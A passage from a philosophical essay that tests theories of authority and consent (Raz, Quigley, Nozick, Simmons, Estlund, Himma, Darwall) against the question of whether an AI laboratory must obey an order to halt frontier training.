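In the four cases where the authority is wrong and the developer is right, Raz's theory still generally requires the developer to obey, which sounds absurd if the mistake is serious. Raz answered by distinguishing great mistakes, which are far from the truth, from clear mistakes, which people can spot without repeating the authority's reasoning. In his example, someone adds up about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps not by much. The total could also be out by thousands without anyone noticing until they redid the sum.

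An exception for great mistakes would defeat the purpose of having an authority, since people would have to redo the authority's reasoning to find out whether it had made one. An exception for clear mistakes would not, and Raz left open whether legitimate authority is subject to that exception.

Suppose an official drafting the halt left so many zeros out of the limit on computation that it banned spreadsheets. Anyone could see the mistake without studying the risks of AI, and an exception for clear mistakes would let laboratories ignore that limit. But the people who run the dissenting laboratory believe the halt is a mistake because they have tested their system carefully and at length, and the order replaces this sort of reasoning. If they are right, the actor may have made a great mistake about their system but not a clear one, so they still have to stop. They can publish their results,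 call the order foolish and press the actor to withdraw it.

Raz also mentioned exceptions for emergencies and for orders that violate fundamental human rights. The emergency exception can hardly help the laboratory, because the halt is itself a response to an emergency. The human rights exception could help an engineer if the actor ordered them to wreck a data center with the night staff inside.

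### Suspicious orders and habits of obedience

Many mistakes are neither obvious nor impossible to detect. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) discusses "suspicious" orders, which are troubling enough to make people stop and think but not so plainly wrong that they don't need to. In one example, a government divides its territory into districts during a pandemic and restricts travel between them. Waivers are slow and hard to get, for good reasons. A resident at the edge of one district has a sick relative a few streets away, across the boundary, who is suffering without proper care. The resident is no expert on pandemics and accepts that the government should set the rules, but Quigley thinks the resident should go to the relative anyway.

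People in this position have what Quigley calls accidental expertise, which is special information about how a law applies to one case. Quigley argues that such expertise makes three of Raz's claims about authority inconsistent: that it varies with the person and the subject, that it excludes reasons, and that people can know when they are under it. Accidental expertise can arise on any subject, so nobody can list in advance the subjects on which they should defer. People would have to examine the reasons an order excludes to find out whether the order binds them.

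Quigley also discusses the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which held in early 2020 that masks would not help most of the public but that medical workers needed them. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, criticized this guidance in *The New York Times* on March 1, and the CDC changed its position in April. The guidance was advice, so the case shows more about whom to believe than whom to obey. But an order could be inconsistent in the same way, for instance if a regulator banned one training run for reasons that applied equally to runs it allowed.

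Quigley would drop exclusionary reasons and have people rely on a habit of obeying legitimate laws. Commuters follow their usual route without thinking, but they consider alternatives if they see construction ahead. Similarly, people would obey most laws automatically but weigh all the reasons when an order looked suspicious. To allow for their own bias, they might disobey only if they were more than 75 percent confident that they should, rather than 51 percent. Quigley objects that Raz's argument against such compromises assumes that people have no further information about the case. In the example of the 100 runs, a developer with good information might override the authority only four times and be right three times. It would then get 97 runs right, two more than if it always deferred.

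A follower of Raz should probably answer that people who disagree with an authority very often think they have information of this kind. All 23 disagreements look suspicious to the developer, so a policy of reconsidering suspicious orders could reopen every one. Quigley replies that bias bad enough to spoil people's confidence about one case would also spoil their judgment about which subjects they are expert in. That isn't obvious, because outsiders can check a record of 100 runs, and a director can study it before any order arrives, while a director's confidence about a single unfinished system can't be checked in the same way. People could therefore examine the authority as closely as they liked without reconsidering its orders one by one. They would sometimes obey a wrong order, but in the example they would make four mistakes to avoid 19.

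This answer is more convincing for the halt than for the sick relative, because the relative's need is obvious and doesn't depend on the judgment of someone with billions at stake. Quigley's habits also fit a halt poorly, because laboratories have had no chance to form a habit of obeying orders to stop frontier training. Such an order would be so unusual and important that all of them would go back to weighing the reasons for themselves. A laboratory that was 95 percent sure of its system would easily pass the 75 percent threshold.

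Quigley lets the threshold depend on the stakes. If a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as losing a safe system, the laboratory would have to be about 99 percent sure that its system is safe before continuing, and so it ought to stop. But it would stop because of its own calculation, much as Wolff's passenger does. Quigley thinks it is partly a matter of taste whether to call such an account a revised view of authority or a form of skepticism about it. The difference matters more for the service argument, because if Quigley is right, the argument can give laboratories strong reasons to comply with the halt but not a duty to obey that replaces their own judgment.

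### What Raz conceded about the law

Raz agreed with the skeptics that people have no general obligation to obey the law, even in a decent state. This follows fairly directly from the normal justification thesis, because its comparison can have a different result for each person and each subject. In one of Raz's examples, an expert pharmacologist may know more about drugs than the officials who regulate them. The law may then have no authority over the pharmacologist on drug safety, though it may still have authority over them on how to drive.

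States claim much more than this, since they expect pharmacologists to obey drug laws like everybody else. As Fives notes, Simmons thinks that a duty to obey the law would have to hold for most citizens, or at least many of them. Raz did not think people had a duty to obey every law, but he thought that particular laws could bind particular people. So he rejected Wolff's conclusion while accepting a good part of what a posteriori anarchists believe about existing states.

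This concession is awkward for a defender of the halt because a leading AI laboratory looks a lot like the pharmacologist. Its staff probably know their own system better than any official does, so a statute banning superintelligence might not bind them.

But the person who knows the most about a system is not necessarily the best judge of when to stop building it. A pharmacologist deciding whether to take an illegal drug for their own rare disease badly wants to get the answer right, whereas a laboratory may lose billions if its system turns out to be dangerous. Raz treated bias as one reason to defer, so expertise alone might not exempt the laboratory from deferring.

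The defender could also appeal to coordination. Even an expert driver has to stop at a red light, and even the safest laboratory may have to stop so that the others will. Raz thought that expertise and coordination were mixed in political authority. Quigley argues that coordination alone cannot create authority, since a tyrant can coordinate people through harsh punishment without gaining a right to be obeyed. That is true, but people often have no good reason to take part in what a tyrant organizes, whereas laboratories do have a reason to stop together if some of their systems may be dangerous.

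Whether the safest laboratory shares that reason depends partly on what would happen if it continued in secret. If the other laboratories would never find out, and its staff really are better judges than the actor, Raz's theory gives them no duty to obey. An actor who shut the laboratory down would need another justification for using force.

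## The consent theorists' case, 1974 to 1999: benefits do not create a duty to obey

Consent theorists can justify using force against a dangerous laboratory without claiming that the laboratory has a duty to obey. Their tradition starts from John Locke, who wrote in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent." Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains that people have some duties, such as the duty not to kill, whether or not they have agreed to them. So a consent theorist accepts that the dissenting laboratory already has a duty not to kill people, and disputes only whether the actor can add a further duty by giving an order.

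Consent theorists also wanted to rule out paternalism. As Simmons describes them, they deny that anyone may decide what is in another person's interest, so even a perfect state cannot claim the people born in it. This is nearly the opposite of the service conception, which holds that helping people gives someone authority over them.

### Records, books and unwanted bills

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gave the best-known examples of people who benefit from something and owe nothing for it. In one, some of the 365 adults in a neighborhood find a public address system and start a program of entertainment. They assign each adult one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. One resident never agreed but has sometimes opened a window to listen. After 138 days, the resident's turn comes. Nozick thought the resident could refuse,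 because a year of entertainment may not be worth giving up a day.

Nozick was attacking the principle of fairness, put forward by the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls. It holds that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a scheme that benefits everyone, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Nozick objected even to a version limited to people whose benefits from the scheme outweigh their burdens. The resident might gain only slightly while the neighbors gain a great deal, or might be holding out for a better program. He also imagined someone who throws books into people's houses and then demands payment, and argued that the householders owe nothing, even if they have nothing better to spend the money on.

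Nozick's objection applies however large the benefit is. The householders are entitled to refuse to pay for good books as well as bad ones. A halt offers a laboratory much more than records or books, since it may save the lives of everyone who works there, but if the actor protects laboratories without being asked, it still can't demand their obedience in return.

The service argument, however, rests on the laboratory's own strong reason not to help kill everyone, not on benefits it has received. The resident in Nozick's example had no earlier duty to entertain the neighbors. If the resident had been running a machine that might explode and flatten the street, they couldn't justify leaving it on by saying they had never joined a neighborhood safety scheme. So Nozick's examples support the claim that unrequested benefits create no obligation, but they don't settle what people owe to those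 they endanger.

### Why so few people have consented

Simmons models consent on promising. People consent only by a deliberate act, done without a threat of violence, that they know will give someone else a right. Very few citizens have expressly consented in this way. Naturalized citizens have, but most people born in a country have never been asked to. Their ancestors may have agreed to a constitution, but people cannot bind descendants who never authorized them to.

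Locke and other classic consent theorists also said that a majority's choice binds everyone, which seems to contradict their claim that only personal consent can bind. Simmons reads them more charitably, as meaning that the founders of a state first agreed unanimously to accept whatever government the majority chose. Later generations made no such agreement. By the same reasoning, nineteen laboratories can't bind a twentieth by voting to stop, unless the twentieth has agreed to respect the vote. Wolff objected even to agreements of that kind, but a consent theorist can accept them.

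People can also consent tacitly, by staying silent. In Simmons's example, a chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented, because they know what he is asking, have time to object, know when that time is up, can object easily and won't suffer badly if they do. Their silence would not be consent if objecting meant cutting off an arm, or if the chairman were also the local magistrate and jailed anyone who objected.

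The actor could try the chairman's method by telling every laboratory in writing that it will treat silence until Friday as agreement to stop. Silence isn't consent if the actor also threatens to destroy the data centers of any laboratory that objects, and without that threat, a dissenting laboratory will object.

Locke stretched tacit consent much further, to cover anyone who travels on a country's highways or is merely within its borders. Simmons replies that these people usually don't intend to consent to anything, and that Locke confused consent with receiving benefits, which might create an obligation of some other kind. Voting isn't normally consent either. Voters may approve of their system of government, but approval is an attitude rather than an act of consent.

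Living in a country might count as consent if the state offered a clear choice between staying and leaving. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any adult who dislikes them may leave and take his property. Most people today never face such a choice. David Hume compared a poor person who stays in their country to someone who wakes up on a ship at sea and can leave only by jumping overboard. A worldwide halt would make this problem worse, because a laboratory that objected would have nowhere to move.

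Companies sign agreements more often than citizens do, so a halt could rest on consent more easily than a state's authority can. If a chip supplier sold only to laboratories that promised to stop development when it told them to, its customers would have consented in the ordinary way. But someone would have to collect these promises in advance, and the dissenting laboratory might have bought its chips elsewhere.

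### Justification and legitimacy

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, separates two questions that he thinks most political philosophers now treat as one. The first is whether a state is justified. An anarchist says that no state could be acceptable, and a defender answers by describing an achievable kind of state that is morally permissible and better than any realistic way of living without one. The second question is whether a state is legitimate over a particular person, which depends on whether something in the history between them, such as the person's consent, gave the state a right to command that person.

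He compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, and the world may be better for its existence, but that doesn't entitle it to bill someone who never bought a policy. Likewise, a state's good qualities can justify having it, but they can't give it a right over someone who has had no dealings with it that create obligations.

Simmons argues that a duty to support good institutions is too general to explain why someone must obey a particular state. If people ought to support just states, they ought to support all of them, which gives them no more reason to pay taxes at home than to send the money to a needier just state abroad. Only the history between a state and a person could explain why that person owes it obedience. So a state, however good, can be legitimate over one resident and not over their neighbor.

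If the halt would prevent extinction while imposing only a modest burden, that would justify it about as strongly as anything could justify an institution. People ought not to undermine it, and they probably ought to help. But on Simmons's view, these facts would not normally give the dissenting laboratory a duty to obey if it never consented. He lists Raz among the philosophers who ground legitimacy in justification, and Raz answered the demand for consent in 2006.

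The point about generality is weaker against a halt than against a state. There are nearly two hundred states, so a duty to support just states doesn't single out any one of them. There would probably be only one halt, so a duty to support any workable halt would apply to that one. Simmons could still reply that supporting an institution is different from obeying it. The laboratory might support the halt by stopping on its own initiative or by helping to pay for inspections.

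### When one refusal can ruin the scheme

Simmons thinks people may stay out of an arrangement that others badly need only if it can succeed without them. States usually can, since a country of millions survives if a few pacifists or hermits decline to become members. Immanuel Kant had argued that anyone who lives beside other people without accepting a common law takes away their security just by being there. Simmons replied that a peaceful outsider is only a minor threat to a secure society. This reply doesn't help a laboratory whose system might kill everyone, because the halt may fail if that laboratory continues, even if all the others stop.

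However, Simmons says that if a state would collapse merely because unwilling people did not take part, it has no right to force them to. This is hard to reconcile with his condition on opting out. Perhaps "merely" limits the claim to refusals that do nothing to others, such as declining to buy insurance. It would then not cover a laboratory that continues a dangerous training run, which puts everyone else at risk.

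The laboratory, then, has a duty to stop endangering people. This duty can apply even if its system is in fact safe, because taking a 5 percent risk of killing everyone is wrong whatever the outcome. But the laboratory can usually fulfill the duty by switching off its own run, without accepting anyone's authority.

Suppose the laboratories can train safely only if they all respect the same limit on computation, and only the actor can set one. Simmons accepts that people are obliged to obey a state if accepting membership in it is the only way to fulfill one of their other duties. If the same holds for a halt, a laboratory that wanted to keep training would have to respect the actor's limit, even if it had not consented.

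This is a large concession to the service argument, but it covers fewer cases than Raz's test. Raz asks whether a laboratory would be more likely to act rightly by obeying. Simmons asks whether obeying is the only way it can act rightly, which is not so if the laboratory can simply stop on its own.

### What anyone may do about a dangerous project

Some acts are justified no matter who does them. Simmons thinks even the Nazi government, which had no right to rule, was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone may restrain a rapist. He also thinks anyone in an overloaded lifeboat may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp it. (Wellman and Huemer made fuller arguments from emergencies.) Similarly, an actor without authority might be justified in cutting the power to a dangerous training run.

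Locke believed in a still broader right. Where there is no government, he thought, everyone may punish those who break the natural law, not only the victims. He knew this would sound strange, and defended it with the example of a foreigner who commits a crime. The foreigner never consented to the local laws, so if the local magistrate may punish him, it must be by a right that everyone has. The same reasoning would apply to the laboratory in Shenzhen if its government refused to join a treaty.

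Nozick accepted that anyone may act in self-defense to stop an activity that puts others at high risk. He also thought that a group has only the rights its members have as individuals. On this view, a hundred governments acting together have no more right to stop a dangerous laboratory than one person, though they might be more likely to succeed.

This right is narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held in 2001 that societies should force people only to respect certain negative rights, or rights against being treated in certain ways. That limit allows a society to stop a laboratory from endangering people, but not to make it hand over its models or lend its engineers to safety research.

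The laboratory might not be free to resist. Nozick argued that soldiers manning antiaircraft guns for an aggressor may not shoot at the planes of the country they have attacked, even to save their own lives, because they should not be taking part in the attack. If a training run imposes a risk that nobody may impose, then arguably the laboratory's staff likewise may not resist the people who come to shut it down. The actor would then have more than a liberty to coerce, because the laboratory would have a duty not to resist. But that duty would come from the danger the laboratory was causing, and the laboratory would have it even if the actor had ordered nothing.

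### Whom the actor would have to compensate

Nozick thought that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they stop. His example is a person with epilepsy who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Almost everyone else drives, so a ban puts this person at a serious disadvantage, and those who impose it should make up for that, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who is forbidden to use a dangerous process but has other ways to make a profit. Under this rule, people are compensated for being made worse off than people normally are, and losing their most profitable option isn't enough.

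Most frontier laboratories would therefore receive no compensation, even for a training run that had cost billions, because they could still sell their existing products. If a laboratory went bankrupt, its engineers could probably find other work, though an engineer who had no other way to earn a living might have a claim. A university would have a stronger claim if an official set the limit on computation so low that its physicists could no longer run ordinary simulations, because other researchers can normally run them.

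Nozick's rule also gives no compensation to patients who die during the halt from a disease that a later AI system would have cured, though theirs might be the greatest loss a long halt would cause. The rule covers people whom a ban stops from doing something, and these patients only miss a benefit that someone else would have produced.

The rule also requires those who impose a ban to pay for it. If a lone actor ordered the halt, everyone would be safer, but the actor, like the book thrower, couldn't bill them for it. It would have to spend its own money or ask for donations. A government could use taxes, but most of its residents have never consented to pay them.

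### Where Nozick's rule strains

Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act: ban it, allow it if the person who does it compensates those actually harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone put at risk. He found death the hardest case, since nobody can compensate the dead. One imperfect solution was to pay the victim's estate and let people sell the right to this payment while alive. After human extinction there would be no estates and nobody to pay them.

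The laboratory could try to pay everyone in advance. If each of eight billion people accepted $1,000 for a 1 percent risk of death, the bill would be $8 trillion. Many people would refuse any price, and young children couldn't agree to one. So if the risk is substantial, the only practical choice is a ban.

Nozick admitted that believers in natural rights had no principled way to decide how small a risk would be acceptable. He considered a threshold for expected harm, which is the probability of a harm to a person multiplied by its size. But the natural rights tradition counts stealing even a penny as a violation of rights, so he could not see where to set the threshold.

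Extinction adds a further difficulty because this test is applied to each person separately. Suppose one project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and another exposes each of eight billion people to an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. Both projects impose the same risk on each person, and the expected number of deaths is 8,000 in either case. But the second project will almost certainly kill about 8,000 people, whereas the first will probably kill nobody and might end humanity. A test based only on each person's own risk can't explain why the first might be worse.

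Counting the loss of humanity's whole future as part of the harm would stop the rule from being too permissive, but would make it too strict. Even a minute chance of extinction might then exceed the threshold, and anyone could claim a right to shut down almost any advanced research.

Nozick also worried about conflicts between two groups that each think their own methods reliable and the other's very dangerous. He was writing about private systems of justice, but an actor and a laboratory could easily be in this position. If the actor enforces the halt with an AI system that is good at hacking, the laboratory may sincerely think that system is the real threat. Each side could then claim a right to stop the other by force. Nozick doubted that any procedure would settle such a conflict, since each side might prefer fighting to losing, and he thought states faced the same problem.

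In his account of private justice, Nozick held that people have a right to see evidence that a procedure someone wants to apply to them is reliable and fair, and that they may resist if nobody provides it. By analogy, the actor should at least publish its evidence before it cuts off anyone's electricity. The laboratory might still reject that evidence, however, and Locke thought that people's bias when judging their own cases was a good reason to have governments. Simmons could agree that an impartial referee would be very good to have but deny that this gives any particular referee a right to be obeyed.

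### Laws without authority

Simmons believes that no existing state is legitimate over even a majority of its subjects. If he is right, most people have no duty to obey the law as such, whether it concerns taxes, nuclear material or AI. The philosopher Margaret Macdonald thought it absurd that citizens of a political society might have no political obligations, and some readers will think Simmons's conclusion refutes consent theory.

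In his 1979 book, Simmons answers that people would still have good reasons to do most of what the law requires. Murder and fraud are wrong whatever the law says. Where everyone drives on the right, driving on the left endangers people. Breaking a law can also disrupt plans that others made expecting people to follow it. These reasons apply to visitors as much as to residents, and few people think tourists are free to do as they like. People can also still judge governments by how just and useful they are. Because few beliefs are more useful to leaders, Simmons suspects that many people feel specially bound to their own government as a result of political indoctrination.

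The point about indoctrination proves little, because a belief can suit leaders and still be true. But the rest of his answer shows that consent theory isn't absurd. The theory changes much less about how people should behave than it first seems to.

If a company used consent theory to justify ignoring a halt, a rival that copied its inventions could likewise say that it never agreed to patent laws and so had no duty to obey them. Simmons could accept this conclusion, but few companies would want to.

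The theory matters most when someone can break a law without harming or endangering anyone. A driver alone at a red light on an empty road may have no reason to wait except that the law requires it, and on Simmons's view that is not enough. A laboratory that trains AI models in secret thinks it is in the same position, but it has only its own tests to show that nobody is in danger, while the driver can see that the road is empty.

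## Raz's answer to the demand for consent, and his critics, 2006 to 2011

Many philosophers who accepted most of the service conception thought it left out a special bond between a government and the particular people it governs. In his 2006 reply in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Raz considered whether this bond could come from consent or from belonging to a community and identifying with it, and he denied that authority requires consent. Over the next five years, several critics made the related objection that someone can be an excellent guide to what other people should do without having any right to command them.

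Both complaints are about premise 4 of the service argument, which says that someone helped by an order has a duty to obey it. If that premise is false, the actor may be right about AI and still have no more authority over the dissenting laboratory than a well-informed stranger has.

### Drug safety and personal treatment

Under premise 4, the independence condition restricts good guides to commands on matters where it is better to act rightly than to decide for oneself. Raz explained the condition by contrasting rules about drug safety with a patient's choice of treatment. Hardly anyone cares about personally working out whether a pill is poisonous. People want the right answer, so an agency that judges better than they do can have authority over which drugs companies may sell. But a patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one may have good reason to decide for themselves,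 even if a doctor would choose better. The agency would have no authority over that decision, however much it knew about medicine.

A laboratory that continues a training run is more like a company selling a drug than a patient taking one, because most of the danger falls on other people. But an order to halt could also restrict choices like the patient's, for example by forbidding people to ask existing AI models about their own illnesses. Premise 3 would then need a separate defense for that part of the order.

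### Rescuers who never chose a leader

Raz also gave an example of authority that arises without agreement. After an accident, several people are trying to help the injured, and they will help more if somebody directs them. Raz held that they have a duty to accept that person's direction.

Suppose a woman takes charge and sends one driver up the road to stop the traffic. The driver would rather help the injured and might be good at it. But if all the rescuers pick the job they prefer, nobody will watch the road, and a car may come round the bend and hit the whole group. So the driver has a duty to go. If the woman had sent someone else, that person would have had the duty instead. The rescuers have to do something because of the emergency, but this driver has to stop the traffic only because the woman gave the order.

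The driver can't escape the duty to follow directions by refusing consent, because they already had a duty to help the injured, and following directions has become part of helping. Simmons makes an exception for people who can't fulfill another duty without obeying. But suppose the rescuers could manage without a leader, though they would probably lose one person they could have saved with one. His exception would not clearly apply, yet it seems they should still follow directions.

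The comparison with a halt is imperfect because rescuers have several things to do at once and need someone to divide the work, whereas a laboratory can stop endangering people by stopping its own training run. The rescuers can also see the wreck, while the people who run the dissenting laboratory don't believe their system will cause a disaster. The example fits better if the laboratories want to keep training up to some safe limit, because they then need someone to set the same limit for all of them. A foreigner who stops at the roadside to help has the same duty as the locals, so if the example applies to AI at all, it also applies to the laboratory in Shenzhen.

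### Whether consent adds anything

Raz also argued against consent directly, roughly as follows.

1. Consent does not bind people to everything they consent to. Someone who agrees to become a slave does not owe a master obedience.
2. So when consent to an authority does bind, some further reason makes it binding.
3. That further reason can justify the authority by itself.
4. So an authority can be legitimate without consent.

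Locke would have accepted step 1, since he put the same limit on consent. Step 3 is much weaker, because a reason can explain why consent binds without being able to replace it. People's need to rely on each other's word helps explain why someone who has promised to help a friend move must turn up, but it doesn't oblige a neighbor who promised nothing. Similarly, the benefits of an operation may explain why a patient was wise to agree to it, but they don't give a surgeon the right to operate on an adult who refuses.

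Raz could answer that the neighbor had no earlier duty to carry the friend's furniture, so an order would not help the neighbor fulfill one. He could also answer that the patient may have had a strong reason to have the operation, but people should make that kind of choice for themselves, so the independence condition fails. Consent matters less when someone already has a serious duty and fulfilling it matters more than deciding alone how to fulfill it. The laboratory seems to be in that position. Step 3 is therefore false as a general claim about consent but may be true of the halt.

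Simmons would reply that the laboratory can have an excellent reason to accept the actor's authority without being under it. The accident is the best answer to him, because there the rescuers' excellent reason to accept the woman's direction does seem to put them under her authority. He could say that the driver has a duty only to help efficiently and owes the woman nothing. That may be true, but the rescuers could have divided the work efficiently in several ways, and her order determined which division the driver had to follow.

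Raz gave consent a secondary role in his 1987 essay *Government by Consent*. It could express people's trust in their government and their sense of belonging to a society, but it could not be the foundation of the government's authority. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, quotes an earlier passage by Raz that helps explain why. People who accept an authority because they identify with a group, Raz wrote, are trusting it to do its job properly, and this presupposes some standard for the job. If most laboratories joined a halt out of loyalty to their profession, the halt would probably be more stable. On Raz's view, it would still have to pass the test in premise 2, and if it passed, it would also bind laboratories that felt no loyalty.

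### What Raz conceded

Raz admitted several limits to his answer, and each makes the halt harder to defend. He accepted that the independence condition only frames the question of which choices people should make for themselves. It identifies what to compare but doesn't settle the comparison, so a defender of the halt can't cite it as proof of premise 3. This matters little if a training run has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. It matters more if the halt includes a university group whose small model has perhaps one chance in a billion of harming anybody, because choosing what to study is a large part of how researchers shape their lives. A halt that broad would need a further argument.

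He also accepted that some conflicts between acting rightly and deciding for oneself have no answer, because the two cannot be compared. Slightly strengthening one side may then change nothing, whereas it would break an exact tie. The independence condition requires that acting rightly matter more than deciding for oneself, so an authority fails the condition when there is no answer. Suppose a dying patient wants an AI system above the limit to design a treatment, in a sealed facility where the danger to others is tiny but not zero. Perhaps nobody can say whether avoiding that danger matters more than letting the patient decide. The actor would then have no authority over that case, though it might have authority over every commercial training run.

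Raz allowed that being subject to someone else's will may remain a problem even when that person's orders are good. He denied that consent solves it, and the comparison with slavery suggests why, since a slave who agreed to be a slave is still at the master's disposal. Raz's concession weakens the case for a halt most when a lone actor imposes it. A company that could close any data center in the world would leave every other developer dependent on its goodwill, even if it had so far closed only dangerous ones.

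Consent theorists could answer that consent helps if people can withdraw it, since an employee who can resign is much less at a manager's mercy than a slave. This is a fair point against Raz, but such consent could not sustain a halt, because the dissenting laboratory would withdraw it as soon as it wanted to resume training. An expiry date, or a court that could overrule the actor, would probably reduce the problem more, and neither requires every laboratory to agree.

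A government also needs effective power. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, quote Raz's view that there is a strong case for denying legitimacy to any political authority that doesn't actually exercise power over its subjects. Much of the case for political authorities is that they coordinate people and rescue them from prisoner's dilemmas, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. An order that everybody ignores can't solve these problems. If a charity with excellent scientists ordered a halt, it would probably have no authority, however wise the order was.

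In the earlier example of twenty laboratories, one laboratory that stops alone reduces the total risk of 64 percent by only about two percentage points. If the other nineteen have already stopped, the last one reduces the risk from 5 percent to zero. So each laboratory's reason to stop grows as the others obey. Because a new actor's authority depends on this obedience, it might have to use force to secure obedience before it had authority.

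Raz wrote that he might be right to knock out people with dangerous diseases and lock them up to protect the public, but that he would not be exercising authority over them. Having authority also does not automatically give someone the right to use force. Even if every premise of the service argument is true, the actor imposing a halt needs a separate argument to justify cutting off a disobedient laboratory's electricity.

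### Knowing best and being in charge

David Estlund gave the critics' complaint its best-known form in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He called rule by those who know best "epistocracy." He argued that even if someone knows better than everyone else what a government should do, it doesn't obviously follow that this person may rule or that anybody has a duty to obey.

In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Viehoff thinks that discussions of epistocracy often confuse two claims. One is that people have a duty to obey experts because they are experts. The other is that experts should fill offices that people already have a duty to obey for some other reason, such as the need for coordination. Suppose a treaty creates a chief inspector with the power to set the limit on computation. The governments try to appoint the world's best judge of AI risk but mistakenly choose someone merely competent.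 The laboratories then have to respect the inspector's limit, while the better judge can only offer advice. A lone actor holds no office, so if it relies on expertise, it has to defend the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts.

The case for a halt can hardly rest on the claim that experts deserve obedience as a reward. Viehoff asks why respect for experts should require obeying them rather than listening carefully or giving them trophies. He finds a better argument in Raz's idea of service. People have reason to fulfill their moral duties as reliably as they can, and following someone with better judgment is one way to do so. On this view, authority rests on the subject's duties rather than the expert's merits. But having a good reason to follow someone doesn't by itself create a duty to obey them. Drivers have reason to follow a navigation app that picks better routes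 than they would, but they don't disobey anyone by ignoring it. Raz also required that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, and Viehoff doubts that they usually can in politics.

Himma argues that people can often get the benefits of expertise without deferring. A patient whose doctor recommends more fruit and vegetables can give this advice great weight and still make the final decision. On Himma's principle, people have reason to give someone's directives great weight rather than defer to them if doing so secures the advantages of following them, at least when their own interests are at stake. Himma allows exceptions, such as an infallible expert or a wholly incompetent patient, but thinks people can get the benefits without deferring often enough to refute Raz's thesis as an account of what is normally prudent.

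Giving an expert great weight can amount to deferring. Suppose the authority, who is right about 95 of 100 training runs, judges a run dangerous, and the developer, who is right about 80, judges it safe. Assume also that the run was equally likely to be safe or dangerous to begin with, that each is equally good at recognizing both kinds, and that their mistakes are independent. The authority's verdict then favors danger by 19 to 1 and the developer's favors safety by 4 to 1. Together they favor danger by 19 to 4, a probability of about 83 percent. A developer who knew only these two records and weighed them correctly would follow the authority every time. The developer should depart from the authority only when its own evidence about a particular run makes it more than 95 percent reliable in cases of that kind.

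A developer with such evidence, and an accurate sense of how good it is, does better under Himma's principle than under Raz's. But if developers who feel 99 percent sure are right only 80 percent of the time, they will override the authority when they shouldn't. Himma recognizes this danger and accepts that deferring may be wise when second-guessing an expert is likely to cause harm. This exception seems to apply to a laboratory with billions at stake.

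Himma's reason for keeping the final decision also applies poorly to laboratories. He says that nobody has a greater interest in his achieving his self-interest than he does. That is a good reason for patients to watch over their own treatment, but a dissenting laboratory is deciding about other people's survival, and those people have at least as great an interest in it as the laboratory does.

Himma also denied that Raz's thesis explains when a state is morally legitimate. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012), he objected that the service conception sets no substantive limits on what a legitimate authority may do. The article replies that Raz did set such limits, though "reluctantly and equivocally." The independence condition is one example, since it keeps the agency that regulates drugs from choosing a patient's treatment.

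### Pension funds and alarm clocks

Stephen Darwall argues that anyone with the practical authority to give an order also has the standing to hold people accountable for disobeying it. For example, someone whose foot is being stood on can demand that the other person move, and the other person has to answer for it if they don't. Darwall thinks nobody gains this standing merely because obedience would be useful, so good results alone can never give a guide authority.

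Darwall's main counterexample to Raz, which McBride (2011) quotes in full in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, concerns saving for retirement. In it, Darwall has good reasons to save and would do better by following a financial expert's directives than by choosing investments himself. He also supposes that he has no sufficient reason to make these choices alone. Both of Raz's conditions therefore seem to hold, yet the expert has no right to his obedience. If he ignored her and bought a worse fund, he would be foolish but would not have violated a duty to obey her.

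Star and Delmas discuss another of Darwall's examples, an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner may do well to treat the recording as binding, but Darwall denies that the clock has any authority, and he thinks a person hired to give the same order would have none either.

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall concludes that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. Darwall argues similarly, in discussing the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, that even if people would be happier in a society that protected certain rights, this would not show that they actually have those rights. Likewise, the actor might have no authority even if it would be very useful for every laboratory to treat it as having authority.

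Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, agreed that the financial expert has no authority but denied that she is a counterexample. Because she is an expert, her client should believe that the fund she names is the best one for him. Once he believes it, she no longer knows better than he does which fund to buy. McBride calls this knowledge symmetry, and it means that the normal justification thesis is no longer satisfied. More generally, Raz suggested that the thesis isn't satisfied when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it represents an expert's view of what would be good to do.

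He named two kinds of instruction that escape this restriction. Some turn a vague boundary into a definite one. Others coordinate people, as when a legislature decides which side of the road everyone will drive on. Before the legislature chooses, there is no correct side for an expert to report, so the instruction gives drivers something they couldn't have learned from advice.

McBride chooses not to read this reply as a concession, but it considerably weakens the case for a halt. If the actor's only claim to authority is that it knows the laboratory's system is dangerous, it is in the same position as the financial expert. The laboratory ought to believe the actor, and ought to stop because the system is dangerous, but it has no duty to obey. The reply may also apply to Raz's own example of drug safety, because an agency that merely knows which drugs are poisonous is offering expert opinion.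 To have authority, the agency would have to do more, such as setting the exact dose that companies may sell.

The dissenting laboratory does not believe the actor, so the two still differ in what they know. If Raz's reply depended entirely on what the client believes, it would have the very strange result that experts had authority over people who stubbornly rejected their advice but none over people who accepted it. His more general restriction avoids this because it excludes instructions that rest only on expert opinion, whether or not anyone believes that opinion.

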